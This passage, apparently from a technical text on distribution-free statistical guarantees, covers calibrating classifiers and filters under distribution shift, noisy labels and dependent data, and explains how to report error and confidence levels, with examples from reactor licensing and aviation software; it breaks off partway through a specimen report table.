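Even a box that passed would protect only against texts that land inside it. Llama's single box contained 23 percent of held-out harmful texts, and smaller boxes raised this to at most 28 percent. An attacker can write something that lands elsewhere, and kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 examples get no certificate. The method also can't translate a failing point back into text, so the developer can't use it to find out which prompts to fix. The developer would have to estimate how much harmful text a verified region covers by testing it on a held-out sample, and that estimate would again have an ε and a δ.

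## Calibration data that differ from the data in use

Every bound so far requires calibration examples and future inputs to come from the same distribution. Developers often can't meet this condition, since they may calibrate an image classifier mostly on photographs and then use it on sketches, or calibrate a classifier on one year's patients and use it on the next year's. Sangdon Park, Edgar Dobriban, Insup Lee and Osbert Bastani developed a correction for image classifiers in 2021, and most later work builds on it.

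Their method has the classifier give a list of possible labels, such as "cat or fox", instead of a single label. An error means that the true label is missing from the list. The classifier scores every possible label, and the list contains all labels whose score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer applies the binomial bound to the scores of the true labels in the calibration set, which allows up to 38 errors at n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05. With confidence 1−δ, the resulting lists, called PAC prediction sets, contain the true label for at least a share 1−ε of new inputs. A weak classifier gets longer lists. If there are only two labels, a list with both amounts to declining to answer.

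### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose the 1,000 calibration images are 900 photographs and 100 sketches. At the chosen threshold, the classifier leaves out the true label for 2 percent of the photographs and 20 percent of the sketches. That makes 18 + 20 = 38 errors, so the classifier just passes. If half of the images in use are sketches, the error rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 percent, more than twice ε, even though the error rate for each kind of image is unchanged.

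A larger calibration set raises the error in use when the mix of images changes. With 100,000 images from the old mix, the binomial sum allows errors on 4.9 percent of them instead of 3.8 percent. If the error rates on photographs and sketches rise in proportion, the error in use is about 14 percent. Lowering δ to 0.001 at n = 1,000 reduces the allowed errors to 29, but the error in use is still about 8 percent because δ covers only unlucky draws from the old mix.

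### Turning old data into a sample of the new

The repair of Park and colleagues has four steps.

1. Give each calibration image an importance weight, which is the probability of such an image in use divided by its probability in the calibration data. Sketches get 50/10 = 5, and photographs get 50/90 = 0.56.
2. Find the largest possible weight, B. Here it is 5.
3. Keep each calibration image with probability equal to its weight divided by B. This keeps every sketch and one photograph in nine.
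4. Apply the ordinary binomial bound to the images that remain.

About 100 sketches and 100 photographs remain. They are independent draws from the new mix, so the theorem applies to them. This technique, called rejection sampling, leaves n/B examples on average, which is the effective sample size. The number varies, but the binomial bound holds for whatever number remains, as it does for the images accepted by a classifier that may abstain.

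With 200 images, the bound allows only four errors, and the true error averages 2.5 percent instead of the 3.9 percent possible with 1,000 images from the new mix. The threshold must be lower, so the lists are longer. To keep an average of 59 images, the minimum, a developer needs 295 calibration images if B is 5 and 1,239 if B is 21.

The guarantee remains distribution-free in that neither distribution needs a particular shape. But the developer must now know the weights, which the original bound didn't require, and the shift must be a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Sketches in use must therefore be as hard as those in the calibration set. Every kind of input in use must also have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. Weighting can't correct for sketches if there were none among the old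 images, or for newly invented attacks on a filter.

Park and colleagues tested the method on shifts built from two image collections, ImageNet and DomainNet, which contains photographs, clip art and sketches of the same kinds of objects. The method met its guarantee, and its lists were the shortest among the methods that always did so.

### What the repairs cost

Rejection sampling discards a lot of data when a few inputs have very large weights. It is also random, so two analysts with the same calibration set can end up with different thresholds. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) compares rejection sampling with several alternatives.

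The simplest alternative requires only B. No error can become more than B times as common, so a developer who calibrates in the ordinary way for ε/B still has the guarantee for ε after the shift. In the example with sketches, that means calibrating for 1 percent, which allows four errors in 1,000 images instead of four in 200.

Another rule requires only a limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions. If this distance is 1 percentage point, the error can rise by at most 1 point, so calibrating for ε − 0.01 is enough. The rule works only for small shifts, and the distance between the two mixes of photographs and sketches is 40 points, far more than ε.

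Pournaderi's own method keeps all the calibration examples and counts each in proportion to its weight. The threshold is set so that the share of the total weight on the wrong side is at most ε minus a safety margin. The margin depends mainly on the average weight of the most heavily weighted share ε of the new distribution, which can be far below B. For example, if a subgroup makes up 0.05 percent of the calibration data but about 1 percent of the inputs in use, its weight is 21, and rejection sampling keeps about 95 of 2,000 examples. At ε = 0.05, however, the subgroup is only a fifth of the most heavily weighted inputs, and their average weight is 5.2. By this measure, the 2,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 385.

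Pournaderi simulated this case with a program that predicts a number, so the prediction set is an interval. The table shows how much wider the typical interval was at ε = δ = 0.05 than one from a weighted threshold without a margin.

| Method | What the developer must know | n = 2,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bound at ε/B | The largest weight B | 99% | 88% | 82% |
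| Rejection sampling | Every weight, and B | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| Weighted threshold with margin | Every weight, B, and averages of the weights | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary bound at ε minus the total variation | The total variation distance | 12% | 9% | 7% |

All four methods kept the error below 5 percent for at least about 95 percent of calibration sets. The threshold without a margin failed for roughly half of them, as thresholds with only an average guarantee do even when there is no shift. With few examples, the crude allowance for total variation gave the narrowest intervals, because it uses all the data and lowers ε by only one percentage point. With 20,000 examples, that fixed reduction widens the intervals more than the uncertainty in the weighted threshold does. Capping the largest weights is a compromise between the two approaches. It adds a small known bias but discards less data,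 and at n = 2,000 it reduced the extra width under rejection sampling from 37 to 12 percent.

Pournaderi also used four real public datasets, on subjects such as wine quality and the strength of concrete, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Pournaderi created the shifts artificially by resampling the data with known weights. Rejection sampling made the intervals 10 to 94 percent wider when the largest weights were between 7 and 58, and 5 to 41 percent wider under milder shifts with a largest weight of 4. The error exceeded ε for 2.4 to 4.3 percent of calibration sets, close to the permitted 5 percent.

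Pournaderi proves that some loss is unavoidable for any method with a single threshold. There are score distributions for which the true error varies as much as it would with n/K² ordinary examples, up to a constant factor, where K² is the average weight over the new distribution. In the example with sketches, K² is 2.8, so n/K² is about 360 for the 1,000 images.

One can also assume that the shift moves each score by no more than a known distance, as in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026). Then only inputs whose scores were within that distance of the threshold can become errors. If the distance is 0.01 and no interval of that length contains more than 3 percent of the scores before the shift, the error rises by at most three percentage points for any calibration set. A developer who wants ε = 0.05 after the shift can therefore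 calibrate for ε = 0.02. This approach needs no weights, but the developer has to justify the distance, which may be possible for a known change in a camera's brightness but is much harder for a change from photographs to sketches.

### Weights that are only estimates

Developers rarely know the weights exactly, so Park and colleagues extended their method to weights known only to lie in an interval. Pournaderi describes a similar rule for weighted thresholds, which gives each error at a candidate threshold its highest possible weight and each correct example its lowest. Suppose the weight of a sketch is between 4 and 6, and that of a photograph between 0.5 and 0.6. The 38 errors in the example then have a total weight of 130.8, and the 962 correct images have a total weight of 761. The estimated error is 14.7 percent, compared with 11 percent for exact weights. The threshold must be low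 enough to bring this pessimistic estimate below ε, with a margin.

The guarantee holds if the intervals contain the true weights, and δ must include any probability that they don't. But Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, point out that the original work found its intervals with a heuristic, training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and gave no conditions under which the intervals are valid. The guarantee then depends on how good the second classifier is and is no longer fully distribution-free.

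Poor estimates of the weights can also make a valid method useless. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, the largest weight was 4.1. A model of the right form, fitted to 250 old and 250 new inputs, estimated it at 6.2, and the method still worked at ε = 0.1. A more flexible estimator, using 1,000 inputs of each kind, gave 36. With that estimate, the method needed a margin of about 20 percentage points, twice ε, so the prediction set had to include every possible value. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) corrects rejection sampling for errors in the estimated weights, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

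Most tests of these methods use shifts that the researchers created, so the assumptions hold by design. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports results for real changes of style in DomainNet. Two methods used labels from the old style only. One weighted the calibration examples, and the other set a separate threshold for each class. Neither kept the error of every class near its target.

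With labelled examples from the new distribution, a developer can use the ordinary bound without weights. However, if the guarantee has to hold for many classes at once, the prediction sets can become much larger when labels are few. In the same DomainNet tests, sets with such a joint guarantee were 4.4 times as large as sets without one with 79 labels, 2.9 times as large with 99 and 2.3 times as large with 149. A filter with one threshold is much easier to calibrate, because it needs as few as 59 unsafe inputs from the new distribution at ε = δ = 0.05. If people can label that many, this is usually better than estimating weights for thousands of old examples.

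### Changed class frequencies

Under label shift, the share of each class changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common but may look the same as before in the patients who have it. A bound on the miss rate still holds, but the joint error and the error of a prediction set can change because both average over all classes.

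Under label shift, all inputs of a class have the same weight, the new share of the class divided by the old one. Si and colleagues estimate these weights without any new labels, by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on old and new data. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people, and that in the new population it flags 26 percent of everyone. If π is the share of ill people, then

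0.9π + 0.1(1−π) = 0.26,

so π is 20 percent. If half of the people in the calibration set were ill, the weights are 0.4 for ill people and 1.6 for healthy ones.

All three percentages are estimates. Si and colleagues put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each and solve the equation with the least favourable endpoints. If the figures are uncertain by 2, 2 and 1 percentage points respectively, the share of ill people could be from about 16 to 24 percent. With K classes there are K equations and K(K+1) intervals, and the algorithm carries the upper and lower limits through every step of the solution. It then passes the intervals for the weights to the rejection sampling method of Park and colleagues. To apply the union bound, the algorithm divides δ among the intervals and the final threshold, which makes 111 parts for ten classes.

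The experiments used δ = 0.0005, small enough that the error rate should stay below ε in all 100 repetitions of a test with 95 percent probability. The table shows some of the larger shifts. Its last two columns follow from the class shares and show how much data remains before accounting for uncertainty in the weights.

| Data | ε | Calibration examples | Share of the class that grew most | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
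|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease survey | 0.1 | 42,000 | 6% → 36.4% | 6.1 | 6,900 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.1 | 27,000 | 10% → 40% | 4.0 | 6,800 |
| News articles | 0.05 | 26,000 | 7.7% → 62.5% | 8.1 | 3,200 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.3 | 67,200 | 4.5% → 44.5% | 9.9 | 6,800 |

The adjusted method met its guarantee in every experiment, but ordinary PAC prediction sets did not, and neither did a version that treated the estimated weights as exact. In the heart experiment, the smaller class made up 6 percent of the old data, so a threshold chosen without the adjustment could have left that class's label out of every prediction set and still met ε = 0.1. On the new data, that threshold would have had an error of at least 36 percent.

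The adjusted sets were usually smaller than those from a more conservative method with the same guarantee. They lost this advantage when the shift was small and data were limited, because uncertainty in the weights then mattered more than the shift. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives tighter limits on the weights, which give smaller prediction sets with the same guarantee.

This repair requires no density estimates and no model of the inputs, so it is closer to distribution-free than the covariate version with estimated weights. It still requires that the shift be a label shift, that the calibration set include examples of every class in use, and that the classifier be accurate enough for the equations to have a unique solution. Si and colleagues created all their shifts by resampling, which guarantees that each class looks the same before and after. A real epidemic may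 also bring milder cases to the hospital, which would make the calculated weights wrong.

### Wrong labels

A calibration set can also come from the right population but have wrong labels. In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) studied how wrong labels affect the umbrella algorithm. They assume that the mistakes are random within each class, so the patients labelled ill are a mixture of people who really are ill and a random selection of healthy people.

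This noise lowers the true miss rate. Most of the healthy people mislabelled as ill score high, so the algorithm counts them as missed cases and raises the threshold. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with the two bell curves from the screening example, centred on 0 for ill people and 2 for healthy ones. If 15 percent of those labelled ill are healthy, a threshold of 2.52 gives an apparent miss rate of 5 percent. The true miss rate at that threshold is only 0.6 percent, but the false alarm rate is 70 percent, compared with 36 percent at the correct threshold of about 1.65.

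Yao and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the difference between the apparent and the true miss rate. Let m₀ be the share of people labelled ill who are really ill, and m₁ the share of people labelled healthy who are really ill. At any threshold, the difference is

(1−m₀)/(m₀−m₁) × (share flagged among those labelled ill − share flagged among those labelled healthy).

The developer can estimate both shares from the noisy data. At the threshold of 2.52, with m₀ = 0.85 and m₁ = 0.15, the shares are 95 and 74 percent. The difference is therefore about 4.4 points, which is nearly all of the apparent 5 percent. The adjusted algorithm picks the lowest threshold at which the binomial limit minus this difference is at most ε.

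One simulation used 2,000 examples per label, with 5 percent wrong labels in each class and ε = δ = 0.1. The original algorithm never exceeded ε in 1,000 repetitions and had a false alarm rate of 26.8 percent. The adjusted algorithm exceeded ε in 8.7 percent of repetitions and lowered the false alarm rate to 20.1 percent.

The correction needs m₀ and m₁, and an error in them can break the guarantee. When Yao and colleagues assumed 7 percent wrong labels instead of the true 5 percent, the miss rate exceeded ε in 13.6 percent of repetitions with 200 examples per label and in 46.2 percent with 2,000. More data again made the wrong assumption more harmful, because the safety margin for random error shrank while the bias stayed the same. When they assumed 3 percent, violations fell to 0.5 percent of repetitions with 2,000 examples per label. The developer therefore has to underestimate the noise.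 An unbiased estimate would be too high about half the time, so Yao and colleagues rely on experts to supply a safe lower limit.

They also tested the method on 4,601 real emails after flipping some of the labels at random, with the limit applied to legitimate emails marked as spam. The adjustment kept the violation rate between 8 and 9.6 percent for four types of classifier, and with random forests it reduced the share of missed spam from 15.2 to 12.0 percent. Even with correct noise levels, the theorem guarantees δ only up to extra terms that vanish as the samples grow. Ignoring the noise is safer for a developer who can tolerate the false alarms.

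Calibrating on wrong labels is safe only if the mistakes are random within each class. Doctors are more likely to overlook the ill patients who look healthiest, and a classifier tends to miss the same patients. Suppose doctors wrongly label the hardest 3 percent of ill patients as healthy. These patients never enter the calibration set, so the limit of ε = 5 percent covers only the other 97 percent. If the classifier misses all of the overlooked patients, its true miss rate can reach 3 + 0.97 × 5, or about 7.9 percent. The calibration data cannot be used to detect that the error exceeds ε.

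### Many examples from one source

Calibration examples can each follow the same distribution as the data in use and still violate the independence assumption. Suppose a developer has 1,000 video frames, 100 from each of ten drives. If the errors on any two frames from the same drive have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the observed error rate is 1 + 99ρ times what it would be for independent frames. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 frames are about as informative as 92 independent ones. If all frames from a drive are right or wrong together, the 1,000 frames are only as informative as ten independent ones. Even with no errors, ten independent examples can't support a limit below ε = 0.26 at δ = 0.05.

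Putting 92 into the binomial sum gives a rough idea of the loss but no guarantee, because ρ is itself an estimate and the number of errors is no longer binomial. Two valid methods are to draw one random frame from each drive or to count a whole drive as one example, as with alarms on language model output. For either method, the developer needs to know which examples belong together but not how strongly they depend on each other.

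Si and colleagues used chest X-rays from a collection of about 112,000 images of 30,000 patients. Random draws from this collection are independent, so a bound based on them is valid for the collection. A hospital that wants a bound for new patients should count patients rather than images, which leaves at most 30,000 independent examples.

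## Reporting one calibration result as a probability of safety

After calibration, a developer has a count of errors and has to explain to other people what it means. For example, in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) calibrated a gate, a small classifier that selects which of two models should handle an input. One model, a random forest of 1,500 decision trees, is accurate but slow and hard to inspect. The other, called the surrogate, is a single decision tree that people can read. The gate uses only the input and runs before either model.

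An input is unsafe if the tree's error on it exceeds the forest's by more than a tolerance τ. Here ε limits the share of unsafe inputs among those the gate sends to the tree, whereas in the platoon theorem it limits the joint error. The researchers used 35 datasets. Each lists 2,000 configurations of a machine learning program, including settings such as the learning rate, and the accuracy the program reached with each configuration. Both models had to predict that accuracy. For each dataset, the researchers used about 300 configurations for calibration and about as many for testing, with δ = 0.1.

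With τ = 2 and ε = 0.2, the gate sent an average of 66 percent of inputs to the tree. The average share of unsafe inputs among them is 12 percent in one of the paper's tables and 9.2 percent in another. The lower figure apparently counts datasets in which the gate sent nothing to the tree as 0 percent, since this would also explain the differences at two other tolerances. Only 18 percent of all inputs were unsafe at this tolerance, so in an average dataset the developer could have met the target by sending everything to the tree. At τ = −1, where the tree has to beat the forest by a full point, only 16 percent of inputs were safe and the gate sent none to the tree.

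Uddin and colleagues also found that, when the gate sent anything to the tree, the observed error exceeded ε in 12 percent of cases at ε = 0.2, 21 percent at ε = 0.1 and 36 percent at ε = 0.05. With an uncalibrated gate that used a score of 0.5 as its threshold, the error exceeded ε = 0.2 in 74 percent of cases. The calibrated gate's rates above 10 percent don't refute the guarantee, because it counts a gate that sends nothing as a success. Over all 210 combinations of dataset and tolerance, the seven violations at ε = 0.1 amount to 3 percent. However, the proof has a gap, because the algorithm starts with the loosest threshold and continues past failures until one passes. It therefore needs a correction for searching, as image classifiers that abstain do.

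### The Clopper–Pearson limit

If the developer fixed the gate's threshold before calibration, the Clopper–Pearson limit applies. When k of the n calibration inputs sent to the tree are unsafe and k < n, the limit is the error rate p at which the binomial sum B(k; n, p) equals δ. This sum is the probability of at most k unsafe inputs among the n. It falls as p rises, so it is below δ at any error rate above the limit.

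Let p be the true error. The probability that the limit lies below p is less than δ. The limit lies below p only if the count k is so low that B(k; n, p) < δ. Let k* be the highest such count. The limit is then wrong exactly when the count is k* or lower, which has probability B(k*; n, p) < δ. If there is no such count, the limit is never wrong.

When k = 0, the equation is (1−p)ⁿ = δ, so the limit is

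p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 300 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.76 percent. Uddin and colleagues list the limits at 90 percent confidence for several other results:

| Unsafe inputs | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 9.1% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 3.1% |
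| 20 | – | 26.1% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

If the gate sends two thirds of the 300 calibration inputs to the tree, the column for 200 applies. The experiment is therefore unlikely to have produced a result of no unsafe inputs in 300, but that result is a convenient example for comparing reports.

### No unsafe input in 300

The simplest report is a pass or a fail. Suppose the developer chose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 beforehand. At a true error of 1 percent, the chance of 300 safe inputs in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, so the classifier just passes. With δ = 0.01 it would have failed. A pass is useful to a regulator who has to make a decision, and the regulator knows how often the test passes a classifier it should have failed. But 3,000 safe inputs would also have produced a pass, so the report doesn't show how strong the evidence was.

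An upper limit on the error does reflect the number of inputs tested. With 300 safe inputs, the error is at most 0.76 percent at 90 percent confidence, and with 3,000 the limit would have been 0.08 percent. The limit means little without its confidence level, because the same 300 inputs give a limit of 0.99 percent at 95 percent confidence and 2.3 percent at 99.9 percent.

The developer can also publish the whole curve, ε = 1 − δ^(1/300). A regulator who requires δ = 0.01 and a customer who accepts δ = 0.1 can then each find their own limit. They should choose δ before they look at the curve, because someone who looks first and picks the most convenient point can't claim that point's confidence level.

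A Bayesian report assigns a probability distribution to the unknown error rate. It starts with a prior, which describes what someone believes before the test, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. A uniform prior treats all error rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. With that prior, the posterior after k errors in n trials is Beta(k+1, n−k+1). With no errors in 300 trials, the error rate has a 95.1 percent probability of being at most 1 percent, and its posterior mean is 1/302, or 0.33 percent. The 90 percent upper limit is 0.76 percent, as before.

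The posterior keeps the full range of plausible error rates and applies to this classifier, but it depends on the prior. With Jeffreys's prior, another common choice, the average error is 0.17 percent, half as large.

### Merging ε and δ into one number

Engineers who calculate the risk of a larger system often want one failure probability for each part. Hulsman shows how to get one from ε and δ. An unlucky calibration set has a probability of at most δ, and in the worst case the classifier then errs on every input. Otherwise it errs with probability at most ε. The probability of an error on the next input is therefore at most

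δ × 1 + (1−δ) × ε = ε + δ − εδ.

If unlucky sets are rarer than δ, the bound still holds, because a smaller δ makes the left side smaller.

Here are the limits for no errors in 300 and the single number that each pair of ε and δ produces:

| δ | ε | ε + δ − εδ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76% | 10.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.99% | 5.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.0033 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.000001 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

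At the usual confidence levels, δ makes up most of the total, so a developer who wants a single number should choose a much smaller δ. The best value here is 1/301, which lowers the total to 2.2 percent. This is still far too pessimistic, because if the 300 scores are continuous and the threshold is at the most extreme one, the error averaged over calibration sets is exactly 1/301, or 0.33 percent. The merged bound is higher because it assumes that an unlucky calibration set makes the classifier wrong every time, when the error in those cases is usually only a little above ε.

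The merged number also does not distinguish between a classifier that always errs on 2 percent of inputs and a procedure that produces a useless classifier 2 percent of the time.

Hulsman's derivation averages over calibration sets, so it describes a procedure that sets a threshold. If the classifier was fixed before the test, its error rate doesn't vary with the calibration set, and the merged number makes sense only if confidence is a degree of belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) treat confidence this way in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They derive the same bound, x + y − xy, for an expert who is 1−x confident that a program's failure probability is below y. To claim a failure probability of one in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91 percent confident that it is below one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues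 call this approach "very unforgiving", because the claimed failure probability can never be smaller than the expert's doubt, x.

Tests without a failure reduce the problem quickly. Suppose the expert starts 99 percent confident that the program's failure probability is below 0.0005. Without any tests, the merged number is about 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, it is at most 0.00057, because a program that fails often would probably have failed by then.

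### Common misreadings

The confidence level 1−δ is a property of the test, though people often take it for the probability that a particular classifier is safe. The probability that a classifier is safe after passing also depends on how many of the classifiers tested were unsafe. Suppose a company tests 1,000 classifiers, of which 900 have a true error of 1.1 percent and 100 have a true error of 0.1 percent. Each passes if it makes no errors on 300 inputs, which should guarantee ε = 0.01 at δ = 0.05. About 33 of the 900 unsafe classifiers pass, as do about 74 of the 100 safe ones, so roughly 30 percent of the classifiers that pass are unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because fewer than 5 percent of the unsafe classifiers passed.

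Another mistake is to apply 1−ε to each individual input. As with image classifiers that abstain, the errors may all fall on one kind of input, so a driver at night may have no protection even if the average error is only 1 percent. Hulsman notes that a guarantee for each input would be much stronger, and that for numerical predictions it is impossible with finite intervals without further assumptions.

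The error level also applies to a single use, not to a whole period of use. If uses are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in m uses is 1 − (1−p)ᵐ. A classifier that meets ε = 0.01 can have p = 0.01. Its chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent, and the expected number of failures is ten.

For a 95 percent chance of no failure in 1,000 uses, the error rate must be about 0.005 percent or less. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 58,400 calibration examples without an error. With only 300 error-free examples, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is 0.99 percent. At that rate, the chance of no failure in the next 300 uses is 5 percent, so the developer can't rule out a high chance of failure.

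Merged numbers are especially misleading over many uses. Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. The chance of surviving 100 uses is then at least 0.99 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 98 percent. The merged number is 0.0101, and applying it to each use gives a survival probability of 36 percent. This lower figure is conservative but nearly useless, because the calculation counts the expert's doubt as a new risk at every use. Bishop and colleagues warn against this calculation and recommend working out the worst case for the whole period directly.

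### Reporting habits in safety engineering

Engineers who license nuclear reactors commonly use a 95/95 rule, a pass-or-fail test with ε = δ = 0.05. They simulate an accident, such as a loss of cooling water, 59 times. For each run they draw the uncertain quantities at random and record the highest temperature the fuel's metal casing reaches. With 95 percent confidence, the highest of the 59 values is above at least 95 percent of all the values the simulation could produce. If that highest value is below the legal limit, the design passes this part of the assessment.

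An ε of 5 percent is more acceptable here than in a content filter because it applies only if the accident happens, which is rare, whereas a filter may make thousands of decisions a day. The rule depends on running the 59 simulations only once. If engineers who dislike the result run another 59 and report the better set, the chance that the reported maximum is too low rises from 4.8 to 9.5 percent.

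For systems that act only in an emergency, such as the one that shuts down a reactor, engineers report the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed. This corresponds to ε. The confidence level often gets less attention. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure, so the assessors reviewed the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could rely more on a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the new figure, but nobody stated how confident they were in it or how confident they had to be. Later tests supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

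Bishop and colleagues also observe that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, sets levels for the failure probability without specifying the confidence required. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard does recommend statistical testing of software, most strongly at the highest safety level.

Bishop and colleagues give an example of such testing, in which 4,602 demands without a failure justify claiming a failure probability of one in 1,000 at 99 percent confidence. A uniform prior gives this number. The binomial bound requires 4,603 demands, so the choice between the two approaches hardly matters here.

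Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, calculate a single failure probability for classifiers that output scores. They assume that the scores within each class are normally distributed, estimate the mean and standard deviation, and put a confidence limit on each estimate. They then combine the resulting error bound with the probability that a limit is wrong, much as in ε + δ − εδ, and choose the confidence levels that minimize the total.

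In a simulation with 200 test examples, the classifier got 3 percent wrong and the method gave a bound of 7.3 percent. Merging the Clopper–Pearson limit for six errors in 200 in the same way gives a smallest total of about 8 percent, so assuming a bell curve lowered the result by less than one percentage point. The assumption can also be false. When Günther and Liggesmeyer applied the method to data on breast tumours, the scores of malignant tumours passed a test for a bell curve but the scores of benign ones failed it. They also acknowledge that their bound has no mathematical guarantee, because it replaces an unknown average with an estimate, although it almost never failed in their simulations.

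### One failure in a billion

At 95 percent confidence, ln δ / ln(1−ε) is about 3/ε, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1−ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. A target error rate of one in a billion therefore requires about three billion error-free trials, which would take about 95 years at one trial per second. If one error occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion trials.

Such targets are common in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical flight systems. They consider this limit reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

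It is hard to show that a system meets the target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such a system averages ten billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. To meet this target, flight software that processes ten inputs per second needs a failure probability per input below about three in a quadrillion (10¹⁵).

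Classifiers can be easier to test than flight software because they can process stored inputs quickly and on many computers at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But somebody also has to check whether each output is correct. For a classifier, the main obstacle is probably finding three billion independent inputs that resemble those it receives in use and labelling them reliably.

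Combining several systems doesn't avoid the problem. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, independently of one another, and the majority decides, the combination fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, two filters that each miss 0.1 percent of harmful prompts may miss the same ones, so the combined miss rate could still be 0.1 percent. To show that it is lower, the developer has to test the combination.

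A good record with earlier products helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a development method that has succeeded n times out of n, with nothing else known about it, has a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of succeeding again. After ten successes, this is 92 percent, far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

### The Bayesian objection to two numbers

The guarantee with ε and δ is frequentist, meaning its probabilities describe what would happen over many repetitions of the test. Snell and Griffiths object that a frequentist calculation takes the true error as given and describes which calibration sets might occur, when the developer already knows the calibration set and wants to know the true error. They also argue that a Bayesian report can include prior knowledge about the data and show the whole range of likely losses.

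They avoid choosing a prior by deriving a limit that they say holds for every prior consistent with the data. For right-or-wrong errors, this limit equals the Clopper–Pearson limit. With no errors in 300 calibration examples, the error rate is below 0.99 percent with a probability of at least 95 percent, and this probability now applies to the classifier the developer has.

This can't be true of every prior. Suppose an engineer is 99.9999 percent sure that the error rate is 5 percent, and considers all other rates equally likely. After 300 inputs without an error, the engineer should still assign a probability of only about 1.5 percent to an error rate below 1 percent. The proof doesn't account for such cases because it uses the same random weights for the gaps between calibration losses before and after the losses are known. That is correct on average over calibration sets, but a strong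 prior can change the weights for a particular set.

The limit can also be very cautious for partial losses. In a simulation with ten calibration examples and a target of 40 percent, Snell and Griffiths's method exceeded the target in 0.11 percent of trials, compared with the 5 percent they aimed for. Its average loss was 17.6 percent. Conformal risk control, which guarantees only the average loss, exceeded the target in 20.9 percent of trials and averaged a loss of 33.6 percent.

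Frequentists reply that nobody can check the assumptions behind a prior. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) says that Bayesian predictors rely on many assumptions that can't be verified or are wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates would still use prior knowledge in the score, but not in the guarantee. The developer can build a Bayesian model, use its output as the score and set the threshold with a calibration set. The guarantee then holds even if the model is bad, and a good model makes the prediction sets as useful as possible.

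The choice of prior can matter more than the data. Suppose a developer believes there is a 50 percent chance that a classifier never errs, and otherwise considers all error rates equally likely. After 300 inputs without an error, the developer should be 99.7 percent sure that the classifier is perfect. Bishop and colleagues think a belief in perfection can be reasonable for a very simple program that someone has formally checked. The same belief is hard to defend for a classifier that learned from examples.

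Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about, such as surviving the next thousand hours. They find that, with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50 percent chance of running for that long again without failing. But they add that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong, and that a strong prior needs scientific evidence.

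For right-or-wrong errors, the best solution is to publish n and k along with ε and δ. A Bayesian reader can then apply any prior to the counts, and a regulator can use a guarantee that doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs. A posterior alone is a poor basis for approval if the developer chose the prior.

### A specimen report

The following report uses invented figures for a gate like the one in the routing experiment. The developer listed five thresholds in advance, tested them on the calibration set and, of those that passed, kept the one that sent the most inputs to the tree. By the union bound, each threshold gets a δ of 0.01.

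| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Event | The tree's error exceeds the forest's by more than 2 points |
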